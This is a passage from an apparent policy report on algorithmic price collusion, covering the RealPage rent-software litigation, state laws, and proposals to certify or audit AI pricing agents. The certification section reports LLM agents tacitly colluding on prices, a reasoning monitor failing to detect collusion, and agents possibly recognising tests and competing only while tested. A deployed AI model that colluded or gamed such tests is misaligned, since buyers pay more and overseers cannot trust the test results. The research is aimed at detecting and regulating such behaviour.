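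The evidence is too weak to justify a general speed limit on pricing agents. A limit that still allowed price cuts at any time would not prevent retaliation or close the speed gap between sellers, and closing that gap would also delay cuts that help buyers. Where a governor finds that one seller's speed is keeping prices up, it could allow all sellers to raise or lower prices only at several fixed times a day. If changes were allowed every four hours, a buyer would wait at most four hours for a seller to match a rival's cut. The governor should start with a few regions and compare their margins with those elsewhere, because the German rule took effect nationwide and left no unaffected stations in the country for comparison.

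## Shared rent-setting software and the laws against it

Economists who studied German petrol stations had to guess which ones used pricing software and could not tell whether neighbours used the same program. In American rental housing, court papers show both. Many competing landlords license revenue management software from RealPage, a Texas company. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage is the country's largest commercial provider of such software for conventional apartment buildings. Its programs calculate a recommended rent for each floor plan, such as a two-bedroom flat, and a price for each unit.

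When landlords share rent-setting software, a governor can regulate its supplier instead of hundreds of separate agents. But those landlords haven't necessarily agreed on anything with each other, so the governor still has to decide what the supplier or its customers did wrong.

### When software carries out an agreement

Trod and GB eye, two companies that sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK marketplace, used software to run an ordinary cartel. In 2011 they agreed not to undercut each other when no other seller was cheaper, and they configured repricing software to keep to the deal, which lasted until 2015. GB eye reported the cartel to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and escaped a fine under the CMA's leniency policy. The CMA fined Trod £163,371 in August 2016.

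Each program did what a person had told it to, and the agreement would have been just as illegal if employees had changed every price by hand. The CMA had to prove the agreement existed but did not need a theory of how algorithms collude. Both sellers could easily have complied by running the same programs without the instruction not to undercut each other.

### How a shared program could raise rents

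Suppose a landlord lets 95 of its 100 flats at $1,500 a month and collects $142,500. If it alone raises the rent to $1,600, ten tenants move to cheaper buildings nearby and its income falls to $136,000. If the neighbouring landlords raise their rents too, only four tenants leave and its income rises to $145,600, even though more of its flats are empty. The landlord therefore gains from raising the rent only if it can expect the others to do the same.

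Shared software can create that expectation without any contact between landlords. The Justice Department alleged that two of RealPage's three products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and projected occupancy. The third, Lease Rent Options, used figures that landlords entered, which had sometimes included rivals' confidential data. The complaint, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Practical Takeaways From the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement*, also alleged that users knew RealPage pooled their data.

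AIRM and YieldStar also had guardrails, built-in rules that could override the model's normal recommendation. One guardrail set a lower and an upper limit based on competitors' rents. Recommendations could go above the upper limit but not below the lower one. If competitors charged between $1,500 and $1,900, for example, a landlord with many empty flats might do best at $1,450, but the software would recommend at least $1,500. Competitors with the same software would face similar limits, so it would not advise any of them to start undercutting.

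The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies in January 2025. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and to use software that aligned their pricing, and that RealPage monopolised or tried to monopolise the market for this software. The claims about agreements relied on contracts that each landlord had signed with RealPage, so the department did not have to resolve the older dispute over whether silent coordination can count as an agreement.

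RealPage denies that its software fixes prices. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), filed in a separate New York case, states that customers never see each other's data, adjust the software through more than 100 settings and often depart from its recommendations. It also states that the current versions don't use competitors' non-public data to generate a price. RealPage had changed the software by then, so that claim doesn't answer the allegations about earlier versions.

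### Rents and empty flats

The best evidence on rents comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. They identified property managers who had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019 and compared their buildings with others in the same markets. Adopters charged higher rents and left more flats empty than other landlords did when demand was strong, but lowered rents and filled more flats when it was weak.

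This pattern partly supports RealPage, which says that its software recommends lower rents when a building has many vacancies or few new leases. If a landlord cuts a $1,500 rent by $50 and finds a tenant one month sooner as a result, it collects $17,400 over the year (12 months at $1,450) instead of $16,500 (11 months at $1,500). The landlord gains $900, and the tenant pays $50 less each month. Any seller that forecast demand better would behave this way, whether or not it was colluding.

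Calder-Wang and Kim therefore also tested whether the level of rents was better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords with the same software taking each other's profits into account. The second explanation fitted the data better and implied an extra charge of about $25 a month per flat. This result depends on a model of how readily tenants switch between buildings. If the model overstates this readiness, Calder-Wang and Kim could have mistaken the ordinary market power of a well-located building for coordination.

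The White House Council of Economic Advisers built on this work in December 2024 and estimated that renters in buildings that used such software paid an average of about $70 a month extra, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, repeats the $3.8 billion figure in *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*, which also cites Arizona's lawsuit against RealPage. Arizona alleged that renters overpaid by 12 to 13 per cent of rent. For a flat at $1,500, that would be at least $180 a month, seven times Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate. Arizona's figure deserves less weight than the other two because it comes from one side's complaint.

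These estimates are good reason to suspect harm to tenants, though the size of that harm is very uncertain. They don't show that landlords need rivals' confidential data to fill empty flats. A landlord already knows its own vacancies and can read public listings, and RealPage says its current software mainly uses those two sources.

### What the settlement requires

The Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement includes no fine. It sets a structural rule, for RealPage's software alone, that separates two uses of data. In *training*, RealPage analyses past data to build a model. At *runtime*, the software applies that model to a particular building and recommends a rent.

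At runtime, the software may use only the landlord's own data and information available to the general public, with two exceptions. First, for a building with less than two years of its own records, it may use data from another owner's building, but only if the building's owner has no comparable building and the data come from a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same outside data for two owners in the same area. Second, RealPage may make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024, but it must not conduct new ones. These surveys involved phoning or emailing competing landlords for their figures.

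The training rules are looser. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' non-public data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Only about 7 per cent of US leases run for more than 12 months, so the settlement treats data at least 16 months old as coming from expired leases. RealPage may not train on non-public rents, except for one model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer and therefore needs the rent in that offer.

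RealPage's three existing models are allowed to account for differences between states but not between smaller areas, and future models must not account for any geographic differences within the country. The Justice Department considers harm from state-level models unlikely because states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint. That reasoning is weaker for a small state such as Rhode Island, which lies entirely within the Providence metropolitan area.

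Several terms deal with features that discourage price cuts:

- **Price limits:** If a recommendation can exceed the upper limit by some percentage, it must be able to fall below the lower limit by the same percentage. The landlord chooses that percentage. With limits of $1,500 and $1,900 and a margin of 5 per cent, the software could recommend anything from $1,425 to $1,995.
- **Automatic acceptance:** Each landlord must be able to decide for itself which recommendations take effect without review.
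- **Letting targets:** RealPage must not artificially reduce the number of flats that the software aims to let, since a lower target can lead to a higher recommended rent.
- **Rejecting advice:** RealPage must not require landlords to accept a recommendation or reward them for doing so.

Under the settlement, RealPage's pricing advisers may not pass one owner's confidential data to another, and the company may not host discussions of pricing strategies at user meetings. The government can inspect the software's code. It also selects a monitor, paid by RealPage, to check compliance for three years, which can be extended by 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years unless the government ends it early, which it can do after four, so there may be no independent monitor in the final years.

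Critics doubted that these terms were enough. In comments to the court, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked how the terms would stop RealPage from coordinating data exchange and setting common pricing rules. It also asked why RealPage could still use some of the data that owners enter themselves. The government replied that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

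The settlement handles the exchange of confidential data and the one-sided price limits well. It doesn't prevent tacit collusion through public rents, which landlords may still use. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents kept prices high with no data from their rival except its prices. But a ban on using public rents would also make it harder for landlords to match cheaper flats nearby.

### Lawsuits that continue

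A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The government has also settled with some of the landlords, including LivCor in December 2025 and Willow Bridge in July 2026. The states that had joined the original complaint did not sign the RealPage settlement. A group of states rejects RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves them with no claims to pursue (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

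Tenants brought their own lawsuits, in which winning plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to class settlements of about $360 million, as Monterose (2026) reports in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The settlements come to less than a tenth of what renters overpaid in 2023 alone, if the White House estimate of $3.8 billion is right. The size of a settlement depends on the risk of losing at trial as well as the harm, so it doesn't show which estimate is correct.

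The same court had ruled in July that five attorneys general could still seek fines and injunctions, but could not bring claims on behalf of residents whom the private settlements already covered (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). Another case, in the District of Columbia, lost its March 2027 trial date. No trial has yet tested the central allegations, so landlords have had to decide without a clear ruling whether to keep using the software.

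### Hotel software in Las Vegas and a message in Lithuania

RealPage cites *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which a federal appeals court decided in August 2025, to argue that its software complies with antitrust law. Hotel guests sued the software company Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip, claiming that Cendyn's price recommendations had raised room rates. The guests dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other before the appeal, so the court only had to decide whether each hotel's licence for the software was itself an agreement that restrained trade in hotel rooms.

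It held that the licences were not. Each hotel had bought a tool for setting its prices and was still free to reject its recommendations. RealPage quotes the court as saying that pricing to maximise profit "is how one competes". The ruling protects a seller that buys better forecasting software and happens to choose the same supplier as its rivals.

The appeal ruling in the guests' case offers less protection to software that pools rivals' secrets, because the guests did not base their appeal on such pooling. The ruling also assumes that the customer still makes the decision. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a federal judge in New Jersey let most of the state's antitrust case against RealPage and its customers proceed because the complaint contends that all but one of the landlords largely ceded individual pricing decisions to RealPage.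 How often landlords follow the recommendations is therefore an important question of fact. Arizona's complaint puts the rate at more than 90 per cent, while RealPage says customers deviate a significant part of the time.

The EU Court of Justice considered a different kind of shared software in *Eturas*, its 2016 ruling on Lithuanian travel agencies. The agencies sold holidays through the same online booking system. In 2009 its administrator told them in a message that the system would limit online discounts to 3 per cent. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined the company behind the system and many of the agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

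The court allowed national judges to presume that an agency which knew of the message had joined a concerted practice, unless the agency showed that it had publicly objected, reported the matter to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts. But because the agencies were presumed innocent, judges needed more than proof that the message had been sent to conclude that an agency had read it.

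The two rulings are compatible because the facts were different. Cendyn sent each hotel its own recommendations, whereas Eturas announced one limit for all agencies, and each agency that read the message knew its competitors were subject to it. The floor in RealPage's software falls between the two cases. It could differ from building to building, but according to the Justice Department, RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices.

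*Eturas* is also a useful guide to fair procedure because it gave firms clear ways to protect themselves, one of which was to keep cutting prices. A landlord could similarly keep a record of the times it charged less than the recommended rent. The ruling is harder to apply when an AI agent reads a message that no employee sees, because the court did not consider whether a firm counts as knowing about a message that only its software has read.

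### New York's ban and California's narrower rule

New York and California have both added rules on pricing software to their state antitrust laws. New York's rules apply only to housing. Under the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, a program performs a "coordinating function" when it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, analyses them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The definition excludes products used to set limits under rent-regulation laws.

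The law then creates two offences. Subsection 2 prohibits anyone from facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, for instance by operating or licensing such software. Under subsection 3, a landlord makes an unlawful agreement if it "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents or other lease terms based on the software's recommendations. Nobody has to prove that the landlord spoke to another landlord, that they had a common plan or that rents went up.

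Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) explains that a landlord may still use software that relies only on the landlord's own data. A landlord can also read competitors' advertisements itself and choose a rent. But subsection 3 makes no exception for public or outdated information. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* says that a landlord might break the law by using a recommendation as a basis for its decision, even if it chose a different rent.

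The ban could also affect general-purpose AI. One of the bill's sponsors acknowledged, in a passage that RealPage cites, that it might prohibit a small landlord from asking ChatGPT to analyse rents on the internet. Such a landlord may have no influence on the market. The law is easy to understand in most cases, but it prohibits much conduct that poses little danger to tenants.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence prices or commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing another person to adopt its recommendation. Both prohibitions apply whether or not the competitor data are confidential.

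Under California's bill, a seller may use the same software as its rivals and follow the software's advice, as long as there is no conspiracy or coercion. Two sellers who give the same language model each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, but that alone would not be illegal. The bill doesn't define coercion, so it is unclear whether a supplier would break the law by making its recommendations tedious to reject.

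The bill also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy to win. The change could help tenants or shoppers who cannot see a supplier's code until a court orders the supplier to hand over documents. It could also expose more innocent firms to the cost of a long case.

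The table compares the settlement with the two statutes as written. It leaves out the settlement's exceptions for new buildings and old surveys.

| Data behind the recommendation | RealPage settlement | New York, subsection 3 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own records | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rivals' public rents | Allowed | Banned | Allowed without conspiracy or coercion |
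| Rivals' current confidential rents | Banned | Banned | Allowed without conspiracy or coercion |
| A model trained on rivals' expired leases | Allowed within limits | Banned | Allowed without conspiracy or coercion |

New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027, takes a middle course. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), it focuses on competitors' non-public information and on parallel pricing. Information counts as non-public if people have to pay for it, so a landlord cannot make purchased data lawful by mixing it with free listings. The act allows free public rent estimates and spreadsheets that a person analyses. This seems the best of the three approaches for tenants, because it targets the pooling of non-public information without requiring proof of a conspiracy, and landlords can still respond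 to a cheaper building nearby.

### Whether recommending a rent is protected speech

RealPage challenged New York's law in November 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It had made the same argument against a ban in Berkeley, California, describing its recommendations as rental advice. RealPage's lawyers argue that the New York law restricts what people may tell landlords, not rent increases themselves. They say that if a consultant may look up nearby rents and recommend $1,600, the state may not prohibit the same recommendation because a computer produced it.

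RealPage relied on Supreme Court decisions that treat creating and sharing information, and giving expert advice, as speech. It asked the judge to apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. RealPage argued that New York's law would fail this test because the state could instead enforce its existing ban on price fixing or write a law against actual collusion. It also pointed out that New York's attorney general had investigated its software and closed the case without taking action.

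The attorney general, Letitia James, replied that RealPage was trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech (May, 2026, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*). Her argument is strong. Members of a cartel also communicate in words and numbers, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects their agreement. If a landlord lets the software set rents automatically, its recommendation works as an instruction that changes what tenants pay, not just as advice that a person can weigh.

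On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing subsection 3. She held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). She therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for the state, which requires a reasonable fit between a law and its purpose. She called the decision a "close call" but found that the law would probably still fail, because it treats software the same whether it uses public or non-public data.

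The order leaves subsection 2 in force, so the state can still act against a supplier that facilitates an agreement between landlords. It also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing landlords under subsection 3. The attorney general asked the judge on 14 October to reconsider the order, and by the end of the month RealPage had urged the judge to stand by it (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The judge has not yet made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

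A state may still be able to regulate the software even if its recommendations count as speech. The judge's main objection was that the law also covers public data, and New York could fix this by limiting subsection 3 to competitors' confidential information. RealPage might still object, since one of the decisions it cites, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), struck down Vermont's limits on the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing. But New York would have a stronger reason for its limits than Vermont had, because sharing confidential rents between competitors can itself weaken competition.

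A state could also require landlords to disclose that they use shared rent-setting software. A separate New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but does not limit what they charge. It survived a First Amendment challenge from a retail association in October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. A similar notice requirement for landlords would restrict them much less than a ban, but it would do little for a tenant if every large building nearby displayed the same notice.

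## Testing pricing agents before use and limiting shared models

New York and California wrote their rules on pricing software after landlords had used it for years. A regulator or governing agent could act earlier by testing pricing agents before firms may use them, or by limiting how many competing sellers use the same model. Such rules might prevent harm that a later fine cannot undo, but they burden firms whose agents would have competed anyway.

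### A certificate for reasoning agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that AI agents that reason in writing before they answer should need a certificate to make market decisions. A firm would have to use its agent's behaviour to show that the agent does not undermine competition. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the governor would assume that a firm using such an agent intends to collude.

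The main experiment put two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model in the test market for 300 periods, with 20 runs per instruction. Each run began with prices within 0.05 of the competitive level, so high prices had to develop during the run. The profit index in the table is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
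| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.44 |
| Same, with notice that the government monitors behaviour | 1.619 | 0.28 |
| Same, with notice that it monitors thoughts | 1.716 | 0.44 |
| Same, with notice that it monitors both | 1.566 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.782 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.19 |
| Same, with Wikipedia's account of how cartels work | 2.068 | 0.01 |

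On average, agents told to avoid collusion charged more than agents told to collude, but earned less because they priced badly. A governor that looked only at profits would have judged this a success, although buyers would lose about 19 per period if both sellers charged 1.900 instead of 1.669. The margins of error for those two prices overlap slightly, but the price with the account of cartels is clearly higher than the one without any warning.

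Other models reacted differently. With GPT-5.4, the instruction to avoid collusion lowered the average price from 1.554 to 1.474, almost exactly the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a similar instruction lowered the price that two GPT-5-mini agents charged from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price, each seller would earn about 2 per period instead of the 22 it would earn at the competitive price, leaving little to cover fixed costs such as rent. These differences are a good reason to test each model. They also weaken the case for presuming that every reasoning agent colludes, since a one-sentence instruction was enough to make GPT-5.4 compete.

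Reading an agent's reasoning cannot replace such a test. The researchers identified the moments in earlier runs that moved the agents most strongly towards collusion or competition. They calculated how the model's internal activity differed between the two, then added or subtracted that difference while the agents reasoned. Subtracting it lowered the average price to 1.494, and adding it raised the price to 1.766. But a separate model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent in every case. A panel of seven models was no better at spotting the change.

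### What the test would have to cover

The proposal sets out principles for a certificate but no finished test. The tester would keep the test markets off the public internet and replace them often, so that developers could not train agents to pass. It would judge agents by their prices and profits, and an agent with low profits would still fail if its prices were far from the competitive level. Each agent would face copies of itself as well as opponents known to collude or compete. The certificate would apply to one fixed instruction template, and extra instructions or further training would void it.

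Some critics doubt that results from such simple markets carry over to real ones, but the researchers reply that real markets have regular seasons and familiar competitors, which make coordination easier. When they added random swings of up to 50 per cent to demand, the profit index stayed between 0.45 and 0.48. The number of sellers mattered more. Adding a third copy of the agent, in a market adjusted to keep the competitive price about the same, reduced the index from 0.44 to 0.15. A certificate would therefore have to state how many sellers were in the test market.

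An agent might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only under test conditions. The researchers suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, because its written reasoning may not show any. After certification, a firm could also reverse the technique that made the agents compete.

### Checking for regret in real price records

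Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing the records that an agent keeps while it sets real prices. This avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it detects high prices only after buyers have started paying them. The audit measures regret, which is the extra profit a seller would have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another.

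Suppose a hotel spends 40 on each occupied room and can charge 80, 100 or 120 a night. It charges 100 on five quiet nights and 120 on five busy ones.

| Price | Rooms let, quiet night | Profit, quiet night | Rooms let, busy night | Profit, busy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 800 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 600 | 22 | 1,320 |
| 120 | 5 | 400 | 20 | 1,600 |

The hotel earns 11,000 over the ten nights. If it had charged 80 every time it charged 100, it would have earned 200 more on each quiet night, so its regret is 1,000. Its regret for the busy nights is zero. The audit therefore lets a hotel charge more when demand is high, even if every other hotel does the same.

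A weaker test would compare the hotel's profit with what it could have earned by charging the same price every night. The best single price, 120, would have earned only 10,000, so the hotel would pass this test despite overcharging on quiet nights. Hartline, Wang and Zhang add in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) that some algorithms pass the weaker test even though a rival can manipulate them into charging prices above the competitive level.

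The audit can detect collusion because it holds rivals' prices fixed and so ignores the threat of retaliation. If both firms in the test market charge the monopoly price, each passes up about 7 per period in profit by not undercutting the other, and this lost profit is its regret. Regret is about 2.2 at a shared price of 1.73 and zero at the competitive price. A seller can always avoid regret by choosing the most profitable price given what its rivals charge.

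The governor also needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The original audit therefore requires agents to try every possible price from time to time. The 2025 version relaxes this requirement by calculating the highest regret that fits the available records.

Unknown costs are a more serious problem. A seller passes if its prices would make sense for some plausible cost, so it can pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. In the test market, 1.73 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 1.29 to make, and the monopoly price of 1.925 would be competitive at a cost of 1.53. Unless the governor can rule out such costs, two colluding sellers with a unit cost of 1 would both pass. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the audit could use the costs that sellers enter into a marketplace's pricing tool. The governor would still have to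 check some of these figures against invoices.

### High prices without a threat

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that regulators can't rely on finding explicit collusion, because even simple learning algorithms can raise prices. The test market shows that they can do this without any threat of retaliation.

Suppose firm 1 charges 1.638 in every period, whatever its rival does, and firm 2's program settles on its own most profitable price, 1.545. These are the prices from the earlier example of a faster seller, in which both firms earned more than under ordinary competition and buyers were worse off. Firm 1 never punishes a price cut, and firm 2 does only what a competing seller should.

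This is a problem for any list of forbidden algorithms, including one based on the simulations Harrington proposed. A ban on retaliation would not cover firm 1's program, which ignores its rival. A ban on fixed prices would cover every shop that keeps a product's price unchanged for a month. Firm 2's program is harmless when its rival runs the same program, since two sellers that both keep choosing their best price end up at 1.473. The harm comes from combining the two firms' programs, so a list can rule out some dangerous strategies but cannot guarantee competitive prices.

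A regret audit works better here if the governor knows the sellers' costs. Firm 2's regret is zero. Firm 1 would fail the audit because it could have earned about 1.6 more per period by charging 1.50 while firm 2 stayed at 1.545. But firm 1 would pass if it could claim a unit cost of 1.24 instead of 1.

Hartline and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Abada and Lambin that high prices can also come from agents that explored prices poorly. A governor might therefore require agents to try more low prices before they enter the market. Lee cites related work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits other prices would have brought. A rule on how agents learn would leave firms free to set their prices afterwards.

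Intervening while agents learn is riskier, because a regulator can do more harm than the collusion, as happened in Abada and Lambin's study of electricity markets. A governor should first simulate the market with and without such a regulator, and measure what buyers and sellers gain as well as the price.

### Two sellers with the same model

Sellers may also end up with similar prices because they use the same language model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case in a theoretical model with two sellers. The language model leans towards high or low prices, and its leaning changes as its supplier retrains it. Fidelity is how closely its recommendations follow this leaning. Below a critical level of fidelity, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, either competitive or collusive prices can last, depending on the language model's initial leaning.

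A simplified version of the test market shows how a shared model could learn to favour high prices. Suppose the model recommends either 1.473 or 1.925 to each seller. If the recommendations differ, the cheaper seller earns 36.8 and the other 11.8. If they match, each seller earns 22.3 at the low price or 33.75 at the high one. Once the recommendations match more than about 69 per cent of the time, the high price earns more on average in the sales records, and a model trained on those records will recommend it more often. A seller that alone cut its price from the high one would still gain, but the records contain few such cases.

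Cao and Hu show that setting up a model for reliable, reproducible answers can lead to collusion, although firms have good reasons to want consistent recommendations and a reviewer needs them to rerun a disputed decision. Infrequent retraining saves computing costs, but it also makes collusion more likely to last once the model tends toward it. Each retraining then uses a large batch of data, which smooths out random swings that might otherwise restore competition.

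Before restricting who may use a model, a governor could therefore require suppliers to test prices separately for each customer. Certification could make the problem worse if it were expensive and only a few models passed, because more competing sellers would then use the same model.

### Whether a mix of models protects buyers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggests that differences between agents help buyers. The experiments used a larger DeepSeek-R1 model in the test market, with ten runs per setting. Prices rose 22 per cent with two patient agents, but only 10 per cent when one cared only about immediate profit and 7 per cent when one could not see its rival's past prices. Coordination failed when a language model faced a Q-learning agent. Prices then ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning, and 8 per cent above if it was still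 learning.

The result for larger markets is less reassuring than it looks. The reported rise of only 3 per cent with five sellers uses the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers lower the competitive price, and the demand formula gives the correct benchmark for each market:

| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Rise above that price |
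|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 1.473 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 1.370 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 1.331 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 1.311 | 15% |

With five sellers, prices never stabilized within 1,000 periods, which is good evidence that coordination became harder. But four sellers priced about as far above their competitive price as two sellers did, and buyers still overpaid when there were five.

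Lee tested mixed markets more directly. Four sellers used the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of these models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table shows eight of the combinations, with consumer surplus scaled to 100 potential buyers. Surplus would be about 102 at the competitive price and 36 at the monopoly price.

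| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 23.5 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 49.9 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 86.1 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 29.0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 35.3 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 57.3 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 81.3 |
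| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 97.8 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that chance could explain. Only the market with one of each model had a clearly lower index than its uniform counterparts. After correction for multiple comparisons, that difference was significant on only one of two statistical tests.

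Lee attributes the differences to each model's opening price and to when it stops responding to rivals' prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices quickly at first, but after about 30 periods they rarely reacted when a rival undercut them. Markets that included Gemini therefore tended to settle at a higher price. The threat of retaliation probably did little to keep those prices up, since the models seldom retaliated.

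The two studies differ on how much having four sellers protects against collusion. Four copies of DeepSeek-R1 took 542 periods on average to settle, at prices 23 per cent above the competitive level. Four copies of Claude Haiku usually settled within 15 periods, at an average price more than 40 per cent above the competitive level. A regulator therefore cannot reliably judge the risk of collusion from the number of sellers without knowing which models they use.

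They also draw different lessons about diversity, partly because they mean different things by it. A Q-learning agent has almost nothing in common with a language model, whereas all of Lee's agents were language models. Their findings on mixtures of language models are closer. When a large DeepSeek model faced a smaller one, prices were still 21 per cent above the competitive level, though the pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models did. With other models, even giving the agents different data may offer little protection. When one of two GPT-5-mini agents could not see its rival's past prices, prices were still 42 per cent above the competitive level.

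A ban on competing sellers sharing a model could therefore hurt buyers. Consumer surplus would fall from 86.1 to 57.3 if two of four DeepSeek sellers had to switch to Gemini, but it would rise from 23.5 to 97.8 if four Gemini sellers had to use four different models. The governor would need to know which case it faced, and that could change with the next model update.

It is also harder to decide which seller to penalize when sellers use different models. When Gemini and DeepSeek competed, Gemini kept the price high, but DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more. A governor that fined the price leader would punish the seller that gained less. If it fined the most profitable seller instead, it might punish the one that had undercut its rivals.

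### What firms would have to give up

Firms choose models for many reasons besides price, such as security, language and how well they work with existing software. A rule limiting shared models could force a firm to switch because a competitor had chosen the same one. The firm might not know that they shared a model, since suppliers don't always reveal which model their product uses. If the rule favoured whoever adopted a model first, it would also penalise new sellers.

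Certification restricts firms' choice of model less if many models can pass, but testing every combination of those models is then impractical. Four sellers that each use one of ten models can form 715 combinations. Results can also vary from day to day. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average profit index was 0.05 in ten runs on 16 September 2026 and 0.65 in ten runs the next day. A governor should therefore repeat a test before refusing a certificate, and should let the firm see the results.

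Prompts are the most sensitive part because they may contain a firm's costs, sales targets or plans to clear old stock. A rival that read them could predict how the firm would respond to a price cut, so publishing them could make collusion easier. Publication would also reveal little about the danger, because no reader would object to the innocent wording that raised prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. A firm could instead give a sealed copy of its prompt to an independent tester, who would run the agent and report only its prices to the governor. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* doubts that governors can verify instructions against collusion in practice, but a tester could at least compare the sealed prompt with the one in the firm's logs.

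A fixed prompt template would restrict firms even if nobody else saw it. A garden centre that wanted its agent to sell off plants before a frost would have to ask for a new test or set those prices by hand. A certificate could allow such changes by fixing only the main instructions and letting the firm update costs, stock and deadlines within tested limits.

The computing for a test can be cheap. Garra's experiments cost about $100 in total, although the much larger set in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* took more than 2,000 hours of computing. A small shop would probably pay more for expert help to run a test and contest its result than for the computing. Suppliers could spread this cost by certifying a product once for all their customers, but this again encourages competing sellers to use the same product.

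A regret audit has a different cost, because sellers give up some profit when they try other prices to produce data. If a seller in the test market tried a price of 1.925 while its rival charged 1.473, it would earn 11.8 in that period instead of 22.3. One such trial every 20 periods would cost it about 2 per cent of its profit, which supports Hartline and colleagues' view that the burden can be small. But collecting enough data takes far longer for sellers that change their prices less often. If a seller had ten possible prices and tried one of the other nine at random every 20 periods, it would try each of those nine about once every 180 periods. That is about once a week for a seller that changes its price every hour, and about once every three and a half years for one that changes it weekly.

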